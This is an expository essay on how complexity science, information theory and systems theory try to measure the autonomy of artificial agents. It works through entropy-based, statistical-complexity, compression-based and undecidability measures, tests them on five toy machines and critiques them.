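# Measuring the Autonomy of Artificial Agents with Complexity and Systems Theory

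## What autonomy means and what a test of it must do

Autonomy means self-governance, from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). For most of its history, the word has described people and communities. Engineers, biologists and AI researchers now also apply it to robots, cells and software, and some want to know how much autonomy a given system has.

Researchers in several fields have tried to measure autonomy. Complexity science studies systems whose many simple parts interact and settle into coordinated behaviour without central control. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, supplies most of the formulas, and systems theory adds an older interest in how a system keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. When Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a measure of autonomy in a Santa Fe Institute working paper, they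 were surprised that the literature had none. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, later compared a wide range of measures on small simulated agents and still reported no consensus on a rigorous definition. One reason is that the researchers who devised these measures had different properties in mind.

### Three senses of the word

In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) reviewed how researchers in artificial life (the field that builds lifelike systems in software, hardware and chemistry) had used the term "autonomy". They wanted to know whether the artificial agents of their day were more autonomous than those of a decade before. They concluded that the question has two answers, because the literature uses the term both for what a system does and for how it exists. They treat a third usage as a broad version of the first, but it should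 have its own name.

That third usage is *operational autonomy*, which means acting without human intervention or approval. Engineers use the word this way, as do most policy writers and AI developers who grade agents by level of autonomy. Definitions vary in strictness. Some authors call any mobile robot autonomous, even a Mars explorer under remote control. The roboticist Rodney Brooks meant an untethered robot that carried its own power and computing, and Rolf Pfeifer required that an agent function "without human intervention, supervision, or instruction". As Froese and colleagues point out, many artificial agents and all organisms meet such requirements almost trivially, and a machine whose designer scripted every move in advance can meet Brooks's.

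*Behavioural autonomy* is a system's capacity to guide its own interaction with its surroundings, however the system came to exist. Researchers who use the word this way look for stable or flexible behaviour, robustness when conditions change, or the pursuit of goals. A system can qualify even if a designer decided what it is and where its boundaries lie. The criteria are vague, and one definition of an agent with its own agenda includes the thermostat. But parts of them can be measured. For example, a standard index of stability is the time a system takes to return to its usual state after a disturbance.

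*Constitutive autonomy* is a system's production and maintenance of itself as a distinct unit. The idea comes from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed for living cells. No robot so far meets this standard, because a robot's continued existence as a unit does not depend on its own operation. Varela held that a system either has the property or lacks it. Others, including Mark Bickhard, think that a system can contribute more or less to its own persistence. Anyone designing a measure has to choose between these views, because if Varela is right, a score of 0.4 for constitutive autonomy has no meaning. In *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, Farnsworth (2018) adds that autonomous agency also requires a goal that the system itself embodies, and finds that only organisms so far combine such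 a goal with a self-sustaining organisation.

A Mars rover might pick its own route around rocks but need operators on Earth to approve each day's plan before it moves. Such a rover has a good deal of behavioural autonomy but little operational autonomy. If the operators drop the approval step, its operational autonomy rises even though its software is unchanged. It has no constitutive autonomy in either case, because engineers made its wheels, battery and computer, and it cannot replace them when they wear out.

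A bacterium in a pond is close to the reverse case. It makes its own enzymes and the membrane that holds them together, and it soon ceases to exist if this production stops. It has a modest range of behaviour, such as swimming towards sugar and adjusting which nutrients it takes up. A mutant without flagella, the rotating filaments that bacteria swim with, cannot steer but still produces itself just as fully. The bacterium also has perfect operational autonomy because no human supervises it, but this means little, since the same is true of a stone.

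The stone illustrates a more general problem. Schroeder (2020), in *Autonomy and the Perspectives of Its Artificial Implementation*, observes that definitions of autonomy usually list what must be absent, such as external causes, physical determination, coercion or control. Operational autonomy is one such definition. The philosophical tradition he summarises also demands freedom from the system's own earlier states, because a system determined by its past cannot start a new chain of causes. Many information-theoretic measures instead treat determination by the system's own past as a mark of autonomy, which directly contradicts the traditional concept.

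Schroeder proposes that autonomy belongs to complex systems whose structure keeps its identity while interactions with the environment change the components. Such a system seems to an outside observer to pursue a goal, but on his account the goal arises from the preservation of the structure. He offers no formula, and he calls his answer on whether engineers could build such a system "at present rather speculative". The complaint still matters for measurement, because a measure of the absence of outside influence would also give a high score to a sealed box or a source of pure noise. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) sets a harder requirement, that an autonomous system must constitute itself as a unified whole, distinct from its environment yet constantly interacting with it.

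### Entropy and mutual information

For most measures, the analyst first chooses which variables count as the agent (the *system*) and treats everything else that affects it as the *environment*. The formulas then calculate how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

*Entropy* is the uncertainty about a variable's value, in bits. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

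$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, a two-headed coin has 0, and two independent fair coins together have 2. High entropy means only that a variable is hard to predict.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

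Here $H(Y|X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known, and $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair. Let $X$ be a fair coin toss and $Y$ a written note of the result. Each has 1 bit of entropy, and so does the pair, because the note always matches the toss. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For two independent fair coins it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so the note is as informative about the toss as the toss is about the note, even though the toss affected the note and not the reverse. For this reason, Prokopenko, Boschetti and Ryan warn in *An Information-Theoretic Primer on Complexity, Self-Organisation and Emergence* that mutual information has no inherent direction, even though researchers often use it to describe a transfer.

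*Conditional mutual information* is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable $Z$:

$$I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) - H(Y|X,Z).$$

Conditioning on a third variable can decrease or increase the information two variables share. Suppose two people each write down the result of the same fair coin toss. Their notes share 1 bit, but someone who saw the coin learns nothing about one note from the other, so the conditional value is 0. An increase occurs with a staircase light that has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and is on only when the switches are in different positions (a rule called exclusive or, or XOR). If each switch is set at random, independently of the other, the top switch's position gives 0 bits about the light on its own, but 1 bit when the bottom switch's position is known.

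The information that two variables jointly carry about a third obeys a chain rule, which an analyst can apply in either order:

$$I(X,Z;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z).$$

The total information that $X$ and $Z$ give about $Y$ is the same in either order, but how it is divided between them can depend on the order. If $X$, $Z$ and $Y$ all record one coin toss, whichever of $X$ and $Z$ is taken first gets the whole bit about $Y$. Arithmetic therefore does not determine how to credit information that $X$ and $Z$ share. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) takes $X$ as the system's present state, $Z$ as the environment and $Y$ as the system's next state, and derives two measures of autonomy, one from each order.

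### Watching a system and setting its state

All the examples so far involve watching a system without intervening in it. An *observational* measure uses only recorded activity, while an *interventional* measure uses what happens when an investigator puts the system into chosen states, even ones it would not have reached on its own.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, show how far mutual information and causal flow can differ in a network of four one-bit variables. A source $W$ produces a fair random bit, and $X$ and $Y$ both copy it. $X$ and $Y$ therefore share 1 bit of mutual information, but setting $X$ by intervention does not change $Y$, so the causal flow from $X$ to $Y$ is 0.

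The fourth variable, $Z$, follows a different rule in each of two versions of the network. In one, $Z$ copies $X$. In the other, $Z$ copies $X$ when $X$ and $Y$ agree and is 0 or 1 with equal probability when they disagree. Without intervention, $X$ and $Y$ always agree, so the two versions produce the same statistics and cannot be distinguished with any amount of recorded data. In both versions, the conditional mutual information between $X$ and $Z$ given $Y$ is also 0, so observation shows no influence of $X$ on $Z$. The difference appears when $Y$ is fixed at 0 from outside and $X$ varies. Under the plain copying rule, a full bit flows from $X$ to $Z$. Under the mixed rule, $Z$ is 0 three times in four, which is 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Knowing $X$ still leaves half a bit, so the flow is about 0.31 bits.

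Ay and Polani compute such information flows from a diagram of what affects what and from the rule at each node. They explain why injecting fresh noise at one point and looking for traces of it elsewhere, as hydrologists do with dye in a river, fails as a direct measure. Unlike flows of water, information flows are not additive, so the probe does not reveal what the undisturbed flow was. Ay returned to the problem fifteen years later in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2021), again because mutual information and conditional mutual information need not reflect causation.

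Both approaches have drawbacks. Observed values depend on the environment in which the agent was recorded, so Albantakis denies that they are intrinsic properties of the agent. Interventional values require the probability of every next state given every present state, which an investigator can list for a toy network but rarely for a large system. Interventional values also depend on how often the investigator sets each state. Some causal measures weight all states equally, while others weight them by how often they occur in normal operation.

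### Four checks on a measure

A formula can be precise and still fail to measure autonomy. Psychologists met this problem long ago when measuring intelligence and personality. They use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a score reflects the property it is named after and not something else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) follows a classic 1955 statement of the idea by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls construct validity the foundational criterion for any measurement system and finds that it has received limited attention in AI evaluation, although *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two of the standard tests to 56 benchmarks. Lists of the components of validity vary. For instance, Jacobs and Wallach's list, reproduced in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), includes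 the consequences of using a score. For a measure of autonomy, four checks matter most.

The score should separate cases whose status people already agree on, a property psychometricians call *known-group validity*. *Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026) tested this by comparing questionnaire scores of people with and without experience of AI lovers, two groups that ought to differ. A measure of constitutive autonomy should put the bacterium above the rover, and one of operational autonomy should put the unsupervised rover above the supervised one. This check is limited because undisputed cases are scarce and tend to lie at the extremes, so a measure can order a bacterium and a stone correctly but fail to rank two software agents correctly.

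Measures of the same property should also agree, which is *convergent validity*. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) defines it as similarity to results from other, already validated, instruments, and for artificial autonomy no such instrument exists. Human psychology does have an Index of Autonomous Functioning, a questionnaire about ownership of one's actions, interest-taking and susceptibility to outside control, but *The Morphospace of Consciousness* cautions that such measures do not carry over to artificial systems in any straightforward way. What remains is to compare unvalidated measures with each other. Albantakis did so for two families of scores that both concern closure, meaning whether a system forms an entity separate from its environment. One family uses recorded information flow and the other uses interventions, and she found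 no clear correlation between them. Agreement would have been only mild support, since two measures can share a mistake. Disagreement is more informative: at least one of them measures something else, or "closure" covers two properties. (An operational and a constitutive measure have no reason to agree in the first place.)

*Discriminant validity* requires that the score not merely track something other than autonomy, most likely noise, memory or skill at a task. In an experiment by Albantakis that illustrates the problem, small networks evolved to follow a path marked with turn symbols. The symbols for left and right never changed in one condition, but in two harder ones their meaning varied from trial to trial, so remembering it helped. Ninety-seven of the evolved agents completed every training path, and their internal wiring differed a great deal. One observational score measures what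 a system contributes to its own state once the analyst discounts its last four sensor readings. It stayed near 0 bits in the easy condition and near 1 bit in the harder ones, with very little variation inside each condition, so it depended on the demands of the task and hardly at all on how an agent was built. That bit was probably the remembered meaning of a symbol, which the agent had taken from its environment more than four steps earlier. Another observational score, for how well the system's present state predicts its next one, correlated at 0.99 with plain entropy, so for these agents it measures little beyond how varied their states are.

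Whether a measure's sensitivity to memory is a fault depends on the concept of autonomy. Bertschinger (2009), in *Autonomy*, presents a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems as a finding. Albantakis argues that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings and should not be left out of the account altogether. She also notes that discounting more and more of the environment's past may leave only the random noise of the system's own units. The proponent of a measure should therefore say in advance whether memory is part of autonomy, since otherwise no result could count against the measure. Noise is an easier case, because hardly anyone thinks an agent becomes more self-governing when its circuits become less reliable.

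Finally, the score should stay the same when the same machine is described in an equivalent way. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 changes nothing about a machine, and neither does writing two one-bit cells as a single variable with four values. Entropy and mutual information for the whole system stay the same under these changes because they depend only on probabilities. A measure that compares a whole with its parts may not, and its user then needs a reason for preferring one division into parts. Moving a component from the environment into the system, however, alters the question, and recording every tenth step instead of every step can too. Krakauer and colleagues regard the time scale as critical because the regularities that their measures depend on are unlikely to appear over very short or very long intervals. They hope that the measures will reveal the right variables and scale, which makes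 it harder to use those choices as an independent check.

### Five small machines

Small examples with fully known rules expose these problems faster than realistic ones. Ay and colleagues tried their own measure on simple automata, and Albantakis's networks had at most four hidden units. The five machines below are smaller still, with one or two cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. All cells update together at every step. The environment supplies one input bit per step, $E_t$, set by an independent fair coin toss. A one-cell machine has state $S_t$, and a two-cell machine has state $(A_t, B_t)$. The last column gives the states over five steps for the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0.

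| Machine | Rule | Start | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | $S_{t+1} = E_t$ | any | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Clock | $A_{t+1} = B_t$, $B_{t+1} = A_t$ | 01 or 10, equally likely | 10, 01, 10, 01, 10 (from 01) |
| Recording coin | $A_{t+1}$ = a fresh fair toss, $B_{t+1} = A_t$ | any | 01, 10, 11, 01, 00 (from 10, with tosses 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Parity machine | $S_{t+1} = S_t$ XOR $E_t$ | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 (from 0) |
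| Delay line | $A_{t+1} = E_t$, $B_{t+1} = A_t$ | any | 10, 01, 10, 11, 01 (from 00) |

The clock and the recording coin ignore the input. The recording coin's tosses happen inside the machine and count as part of the system. The parity machine keeps its state when the input is 0 and flips it when the input is 1. Its state therefore shows whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, relative to a starting state that the observer does not know. None of the five machines makes or repairs its own cells or affects the input bits, so they can serve only as negative examples of constitutive autonomy.

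The copier comes closest to an agreed case of a system without autonomy, because the environment determines its every state. The others are debatable. The clock runs by itself but responds to nothing. The recording coin is independent of its environment, but it stores only noise. The delay line has memory, but it holds only what the environment put there. The parity machine's next state depends as much on its present state as on the input.

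Someone who watches only the cells cannot tell the copier from the parity machine, because each shows a stream of fair coin tosses. They also cannot tell the recording coin from the delay line, because in both a random bit appears in one cell and moves to the other a step later. A record of the inputs distinguishes the machines in each pair. But even a complete record of the clock contains only the states 01 and 10, so it doesn't show that the clock stops if an investigator sets both cells to 0. Each cell then copies a 0 from the other at every step.

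## Autonomy as complexity and self-organisation

The clock is too rigid to govern itself, and the recording coin is too random. Many complexity researchers conclude that an autonomous system must lie between these extremes, with enough order to remain the same system and enough variety to cope with a changing environment. If they are right, an analyst could estimate a system's autonomy from a record of its activity, without knowing what the system is for or how it works inside.

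Random Boolean networks provide the best-known support for this view. Stuart Kauffman introduced them in 1969 as models of gene regulation. Each node is 0 or 1, and a lookup table determines its next value from the current values of other nodes, called its inputs. The wiring and the tables are chosen at random and then stay fixed. With few inputs per node, most nodes freeze at one value and disturbances die out, while with many inputs the network becomes chaotic, so most nodes keep changing and small disturbances spread. In the critical regime between the two, some nodes change while others stay constant. Kauffman and the artificial-life researcher Christopher Langton argued that life and computation need this balance because frozen networks cannot respond to change and chaotic ones cannot retain information.

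Some evidence also comes from artificial agents. Braccini, Roli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Criticality of Adaptive Boolean Network Robots*, used random Boolean networks to control robots that adjusted some of their own parameters while running to improve a performance score. Robots with critical networks reached higher average and maximum performance than robots with ordered or disordered ones. *Sensory–Motor Loop Adaptation in Boolean Network Robots* also reports that only the dynamical regime of the network matters, and connects the result to autonomy. Its robots adapted towards homeostasis, the maintenance of a steady internal condition, on the reasoning that a robot that can preserve itself can then optimise other tasks. Those results come only from simulation. I take the two studies as fair evidence that critical dynamics help an agent to adapt, but as much weaker evidence that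 they amount to autonomy, because the experimenters chose what the robots adapted towards.

### Entropy-based measures of complexity

Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson (2013), in *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis*, turned the idea into formulas. They began with axioms, so that critics could argue about what a measure should do before arguing about the measure itself. *Emergence*, $E$, is the information that a process produces, which they equate with its entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a process with $b$ possible symbols,

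$$E = -\frac{1}{\log_2 b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

*Self-organisation* is the opposite, $1-E$, and *complexity* is the balance of the two:

$$C = 4E(1-E).$$

The factor of 4 makes the maximum complexity 1, reached at $E = 0.5$. The repeating string 00010001… has three 0s for every 1, so its emergence is 0.81, its self-organisation 0.19 and its complexity 0.61.

Two further measures concern the system as a whole. Homeostasis is the average share of variables that keep their value from one step to the next. Autopoiesis, or self-production, becomes a ratio:

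$$\text{autopoiesis ratio} = \frac{C_{\text{system}}}{C_{\text{environment}}}.$$

Fernández and colleagues treat autopoiesis as a matter of degree because a bacterium can reproduce by itself, while a virus needs a host cell. They put complexity in the numerator, rather than emergence or self-organisation, because a system with very high emergence could not produce the same patterns in different environments, and one with very high self-organisation could not adapt to changes. They also cite the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which requires a controller to have at least as many states as the thing it controls. They infer that a successful controller should have a ratio above 1.

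The complexity formula behaves as intended on random Boolean networks. Fernández and colleagues generated 1,000 networks of 100 nodes for each level of connectivity, ran each for 1,000 steps and measured the next 1,000. Sparse networks had high self-organisation and homeostasis, while dense ones had high emergence and a homeostasis of about 0.5, the value for unrelated states. Complexity was highest at two to three connections per node, the critical regime.

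The autopoiesis ratio is harder to interpret. Fernández and colleagues tested it by letting a network of 96 nodes drive a network of 32 nodes, with no influence in return. When the driving network had two or three connections per node, the ratio was below 1 in nine of ten combinations, from which they infer that the environment dominated the system's patterns. The highest ratio, 3.4, came from an inner network with one connection per node and an environment with five. But a network with one connection per node is in the ordered regime, where most nodes freeze, and an environment with five is chaotic, so its complexity, the ratio's denominator, is low. The ratio therefore does not show whether the inner network produced its own patterns or merely filtered the noise from outside. Cutting the link and measuring the inner network alone would answer this.

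Their other case was an Arctic lake, simulated with a deterministic ecosystem model. They sorted each variable's daily values over a year into ten equal bins between its minimum and maximum. Among the 20 physical and chemical variables, emergence ranged from 0.44 for acidity at the lake bottom to 0.95 for mixing between zones. Complexity ranged from 0.20 for mixing to 0.998 for the flow of water in and out. Homeostasis averaged 0.96 and fell to 0.60 on day 116, while light and temperature were rising. The algae and other photosynthetic organisms were more complex than either the nutrients or the physical and chemical variables, both in open water and at the bottom. Fernández and colleagues conclude that the living part of the lake is more autonomous than its surroundings.

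The ordering is right, but the values behind it give little reason to trust it. The flow of water scores nearly the maximum complexity, although it doesn't govern itself in any sense. Acidity at the bottom scores 0.99, although it stayed between pH 6.4 and 6.6 all year. Dividing the whole pH scale from 0 to 14 into ten equal bins would put all those readings in one bin and make the complexity 0. Fernández and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend binning over the range within which the system stays viable, if that range is known.

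### The same formulas on the five machines

If we treat the sequence of values in each machine's last cell as its output, four of the five machines emit fair coin flips, and the clock emits 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Counting single symbols gives equal numbers of 0s and 1s for all five, so the clock's regular output and the other machines' random output both get $E = 1$ and complexity 0.

In overlapping two-symbol blocks, the clock produces only 01 and 10, equally often. Their entropy is 1 bit out of a possible 2, so $E = 0.5$ and complexity is 1, the maximum. The other four machines produce all four blocks equally often, so their complexity stays at 0. The clock's homeostasis depends just as much on the analyst's choices. It is 0 when the analyst compares successive steps, because both cells flip every time, and 1 when comparing every second step.

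With coin-toss input, the environment also has complexity 0. When complexity is calculated from single symbols, the autopoiesis ratio is then 0/0 for every machine, which Fernández and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. If the input is instead 1 with probability 0.9, independently at each step, the environment's complexity is 0.996. The copier's output has the same statistics as its input, so its complexity is also 0.996 and its autopoiesis ratio is 1. The ratio is 1 for any bias that gives the environment some complexity. Yet by one of the axioms, the ratio should be 0 when the environment produces all of the system's information.

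| Machine | Complexity, fair input, single symbols | Complexity, fair input, overlapping pairs | Autopoiesis ratio, biased input, single symbols | Autopoiesis ratio, biased input, overlapping pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.004 |
| Recording coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Delay line | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On single symbols, the copier and the delay line score higher than the other three, even though they only repeat what the environment sends. Noise can raise the score further. If 99% of inputs are 1, the environment's complexity drops to 0.30. A copier with a faulty wire that flips one bit in ten then outputs 1 about 89% of the time, which gives almost the maximum complexity. Its autopoiesis ratio rises to 3.4, so the fault more than triples its measured autonomy.

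The ratio compares two separately computed numbers and ignores whether the system depends on the environment. Fernández and colleagues rejected mutual information for this purpose because things can occur together without one causing the other, and Ay and Polani's four-variable network shows that this concern is justified. But the ratio has no term for dependence of any kind, so it cannot satisfy an axiom about dependence.

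Fernández and colleagues partly answer this. They point out that the string 1010101010 has $E = 1$ when read symbol by symbol and $E = 0$ when read in non-overlapping pairs, and they advise analysts to justify their choice of scale and plot the measures at several. For the lake, the results changed a good deal between two and eight bins but very little between eight and 64. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) gives another reason to look at more than one scale. Its simulated agents gather into long chains without any explicit long-range attraction. Single-site entropy misses this collective pattern, and whole-cluster entropy is too coarse to show how it forms, so the paper calls for a measure at the level of neighbourhoods.

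A multi-scale profile shows that the clock isn't noise, but not which scale to trust. In overlapping blocks of length $L$, the clock has $E = 1/L$, so its complexity is 0, 1, 0.89 and 0.75 for lengths one to four, then falls towards 0 without levelling off at a higher value. No profile can help with the copier, because its output has the same statistics as its input at every block length, so the ratio is 1 at every scale where it is defined.

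In *Comment on "Simple Measure for Complexity"*, Crutchfield, Feldman and Shalizi (1999) criticised a measure of the same form as $4E(1-E)$, disorder multiplied by one minus disorder, because it depends only on disorder. Systems with very different structures can therefore get the same score. For example, a coin that lands heads 11% of the time has $E = 0.5$ and the maximum complexity of 1, although its tosses are independent and contain no pattern.

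In *Response to Comments on "Simple Measure for Complexity"*, Shiner, Davison and Landsberg defend their measure against criticism by arguing that disorder depends on which maximum entropy one divides by, and that different questions call for different maxima. They add that their measure needs far less information about a system than the alternatives do, and they are happy for it to have another name if someone dislikes "complexity". This is a reasonable defence of a descriptive statistic, but it does not carry over to a measure of autonomy, which fails its purpose if it measures something else.

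### Statistical complexity and its growth

The alternative that Crutchfield and colleagues favour begins with prediction. Two past sequences belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next. An ideal forecaster can then forget the details of the past and remember only the causal state. *Statistical complexity* is the entropy of these states:

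$$C_\mu = -\sum_{s} p(s)\log_2 p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of causal state $s$. *Computational Mechanics* (1999) proves that the model built from causal states, known as an ε-machine, is the smallest one that predicts as accurately as possible. Since predicting a process amounts to being able to reproduce it, *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) also describes statistical complexity as the least information needed to reproduce the process.

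The clock's output alternates between 0 and 1, so its last symbol determines the next. It therefore has two equally likely causal states and a statistical complexity of 1 bit. For the other four machines, the next symbol is a fair coin flip whatever the past, so each has a single causal state and a complexity of 0. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) separates statistical complexity, which is the information a process stores in its causal states, from the new information it produces per step. The clock produces 0 bits of new information per step, and each of the other machines produces 1 bit. The formula $4E(1-E)$ is computed from a single number that mixes stored and new information.

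Statistical complexity also ranks the copier and the parity machine more sensibly than the autopoiesis ratio does when the input is biased. If the input is 1 nine times in ten, the copier's output is still a series of independent tosses, so its complexity stays at 0. The parity machine now flips nine times in ten, so its last state helps to predict its next, and its complexity is 1 bit. However, the parity machine's complexity jumps from 0 to 1 bit with any bias at all, even if the input is 1 in 50.1% of cases and an observer would need a very long record to notice the difference from a fair coin.

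Statistical complexity also depends on what the observer records. If an observer of the original machines records both cells instead of one, the value in cell A predicts the next value in cell B. The recording coin and the delay line then have 1 bit of statistical complexity, the same as the clock. Longer cycles have more, and a digital clock that runs through all 86,400 seconds of the day has 16.4 bits. Statistical complexity is therefore low for constant output and independent noise, but it can be very high for a rigid routine. It measures how much of the past matters to the future, so it is closer to a measure of memory than of self-government.

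Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata*, use statistical complexity to define self-organisation. They reject the common idea that a system organises itself when its thermodynamic entropy falls. Some magnetic systems at low temperature have very low entropy but no significant organisation. Organisms are the standard example of organisation, even though they are thoroughly mixed at the molecular level, and some biological structures form because their formation increases entropy. The quantity $1-E$ has a similar weakness, since a stone whose recorded state never changes gets the maximum value.

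In *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors*, Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger define self-organisation using statistical complexity instead of falling entropy. A system has organised between two times if its statistical complexity has risen, and it has *self*-organised if outside agents did not cause all of the rise. For systems spread out in space, they define causal states at each point. A point's past is everything that could have influenced it, given the maximum speed at which influence travels, and its future is everything it could influence.

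Shalizi and colleagues tested the definition on cyclic cellular automata, grids of cells that each have one of four colours arranged in a cycle. A cell moves on to the next colour if at least $T$ of its neighbours have that colour. From random starting colours, the grid settles into local oscillations at $T = 1$, spiral waves at $T = 2$, shifting "turbulence" at $T = 3$ and static blocks of colour at $T = 4$. Judging by eye, they expected the spirals to be the most organised, followed by turbulence and then the blocks, but they could not say where the oscillations belonged.

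They ran 30 simulations at each threshold on grids of 300 by 300 cells. At each step they grouped pasts whose observed futures did not differ significantly, and computed the entropy of the groups. Complexity rose to a plateau in all four cases. The plateau was highest for the spirals, followed by turbulence, the blocks and the oscillations. This matches the expected order for three of the patterns, but nobody had made a prediction about the fourth. This is still one of the few cases in this literature where the researchers checked a score against a stated intuition.

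The tests did not cover the condition that matters most for autonomy, which is that the rise in complexity is not caused from outside. An isolated automaton has no outside agents, so any organisation it acquires is its own. Shalizi and colleagues say they lack a way to work out how much of the rise the input caused in systems with structured input. For example, if the copier's input switches from coin tosses to a steady alternation of 0 and 1, the statistical complexity of its output rises from 0 to 1 bit, entirely because of the input. They suggest treating the question as one of causal inference, or replacing the input with statistically similar noise to see how the rise changes. Structured input is normal for artificial agents, since any robot with a camera receives it.

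ε-machines are also hard to estimate from data. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) identifies the lack of a general-purpose way to construct them as the approach's main drawback. The clustering method of Shalizi and colleagues converges on the right states as data accumulate, but the analyst has to discretise the data and limit how far into the past and future the method looks.

### Compressing the response to a stimulus

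Algorithmic information theory avoids probabilities and asks how long a description a particular string needs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $s$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a given universal computer $T$:

$$K_T(s) = \min\{|p| : T(p) = s\}.$$

The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short loop can print a hundred 1s, but a program that prints the results of a hundred coin tosses usually has to contain the whole list. No program can calculate $K$ for every string, but an ordinary file compressor gives an upper limit.

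Zenil (2014), in *Quantifying Natural and Artificial Intelligence in Robots and Natural Systems*, builds a behavioural test on this basis, with Alan Turing's imitation game as the model. Turing's interrogator asks questions and judges the answers. In Zenil's version, the questions are different inputs or starting conditions, and a compression program examines the output. Write $c(M_t(i_j))$ for the compressed length of what system $M$ does in $t$ steps after input $i_j$. For $n$ inputs, the average difference per step is

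$$\frac{1}{t(n-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left|c(M_t(i_{j+1})) - c(M_t(i_j))\right|.$$

Zenil fits a curve to such differences for runs of increasing length and calls the curve's slope the system's *programmability*. A system that ignores its inputs should score close to 0, whether it behaves simply or randomly.

Zenil illustrates the compression step with elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The output of rule 30 is very hard to compress, while that of simpler rules compresses easily. Earlier work with the same approach identified rules whose behaviour changes drastically with the starting row. He also describes simulations of porphyrins, a family of molecules found in blood, in which changing the temperature and binding properties made the molecules assemble into different shapes.

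The robots in the paper's title are hypothetical. Zenil explains how an examiner could record a robotic arm's movements on three planes, pair them with the stimuli and compress the result. An assembly-line arm that repeats one motion regardless of its surroundings would score low. He also sketches a chart that sorts systems by how much they vary and how controllable they are. Rocks hardly vary, weather varies a lot but is hard to control, and organisms and computers are both variable and controllable. The chart contains no measured values, and Zenil deliberately leaves out numerical evaluations of the measure.

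To illustrate the measure, suppose each of the five machines receives a long run of 0s and then a long run of coin tosses. The copier, the delay line and the parity machine give constant output for the 0s and incompressible output for the coin tosses, so the difference in compressed length grows by about 1 bit per step. The clock's output is the same both times, and the recording coin produces two incompressible records of about equal compressed length. The copier therefore ties with the delay line and the parity machine for the top score.

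That is a sensible result for programmability, since nothing is easier to steer than a copier. But Zenil presents the test as a step towards measuring both the ability to react to the environment and the ability to control one's own behaviour, and it only addresses the first. Under some conceptions of autonomy the two pull in opposite directions. An agent that does whatever its latest input dictates would get a higher score than one that holds to its own course under varied inputs. (Albantakis applied a different compression measure, based on the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, to her evolved agents.)

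### Autonomy as undecidability

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) treats the limits of computation as a mark of autonomy, claiming that an outside observer can never have a general method for predicting a truly autonomous system. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, determining whether a given program will ever stop. A process is *computationally irreducible* if running it is the fastest way to find its outcome.

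Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it meets three conditions. Its internal states must not depend solely on immediate input, its internal logic must help generate its actions, and it must read from and write to its environment. If such an agent can achieve arbitrary goals, it can simulate a universal computer, using its internal states as the control unit and the environment as the memory tape. The agent is therefore Turing-complete, which means that it can run any program. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, at least one kind of question about the agent's future is undecidable.

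Azadi then moves from undecidability to irreducibility. In an irreducible environment, no one, including the agent, can calculate a complete plan in advance. The agent has to work out its path step by step as it acts, and Azadi identifies agency with this capacity to reach goals through a process that outsiders cannot fully predict.

A clear advantage of the proposal over entropy is that the recording coin's noise does not make it count as more autonomous, since a universal computer can be unpredictable without any random events. The proposal also accounts for the common intuition that self-governing beings can surprise us, but its proof has serious gaps.

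The theorem depends mostly on the phrase "arbitrary goals". On a plain reading, a parity machine that also writes its state on the next square of a tape and moves on meets all three conditions, yet anyone who knows its starting state and input can easily calculate everything it will do. Universality comes only from the assumption that the agent can achieve any goal, including any computation, which is very nearly the definition of Turing-completeness. One version of the paper describes its definition of autonomy as "constructed precisely to guarantee the components needed" for simulating a universal machine. The theorem does not cover a bacterium, which cannot pursue arbitrary goals.

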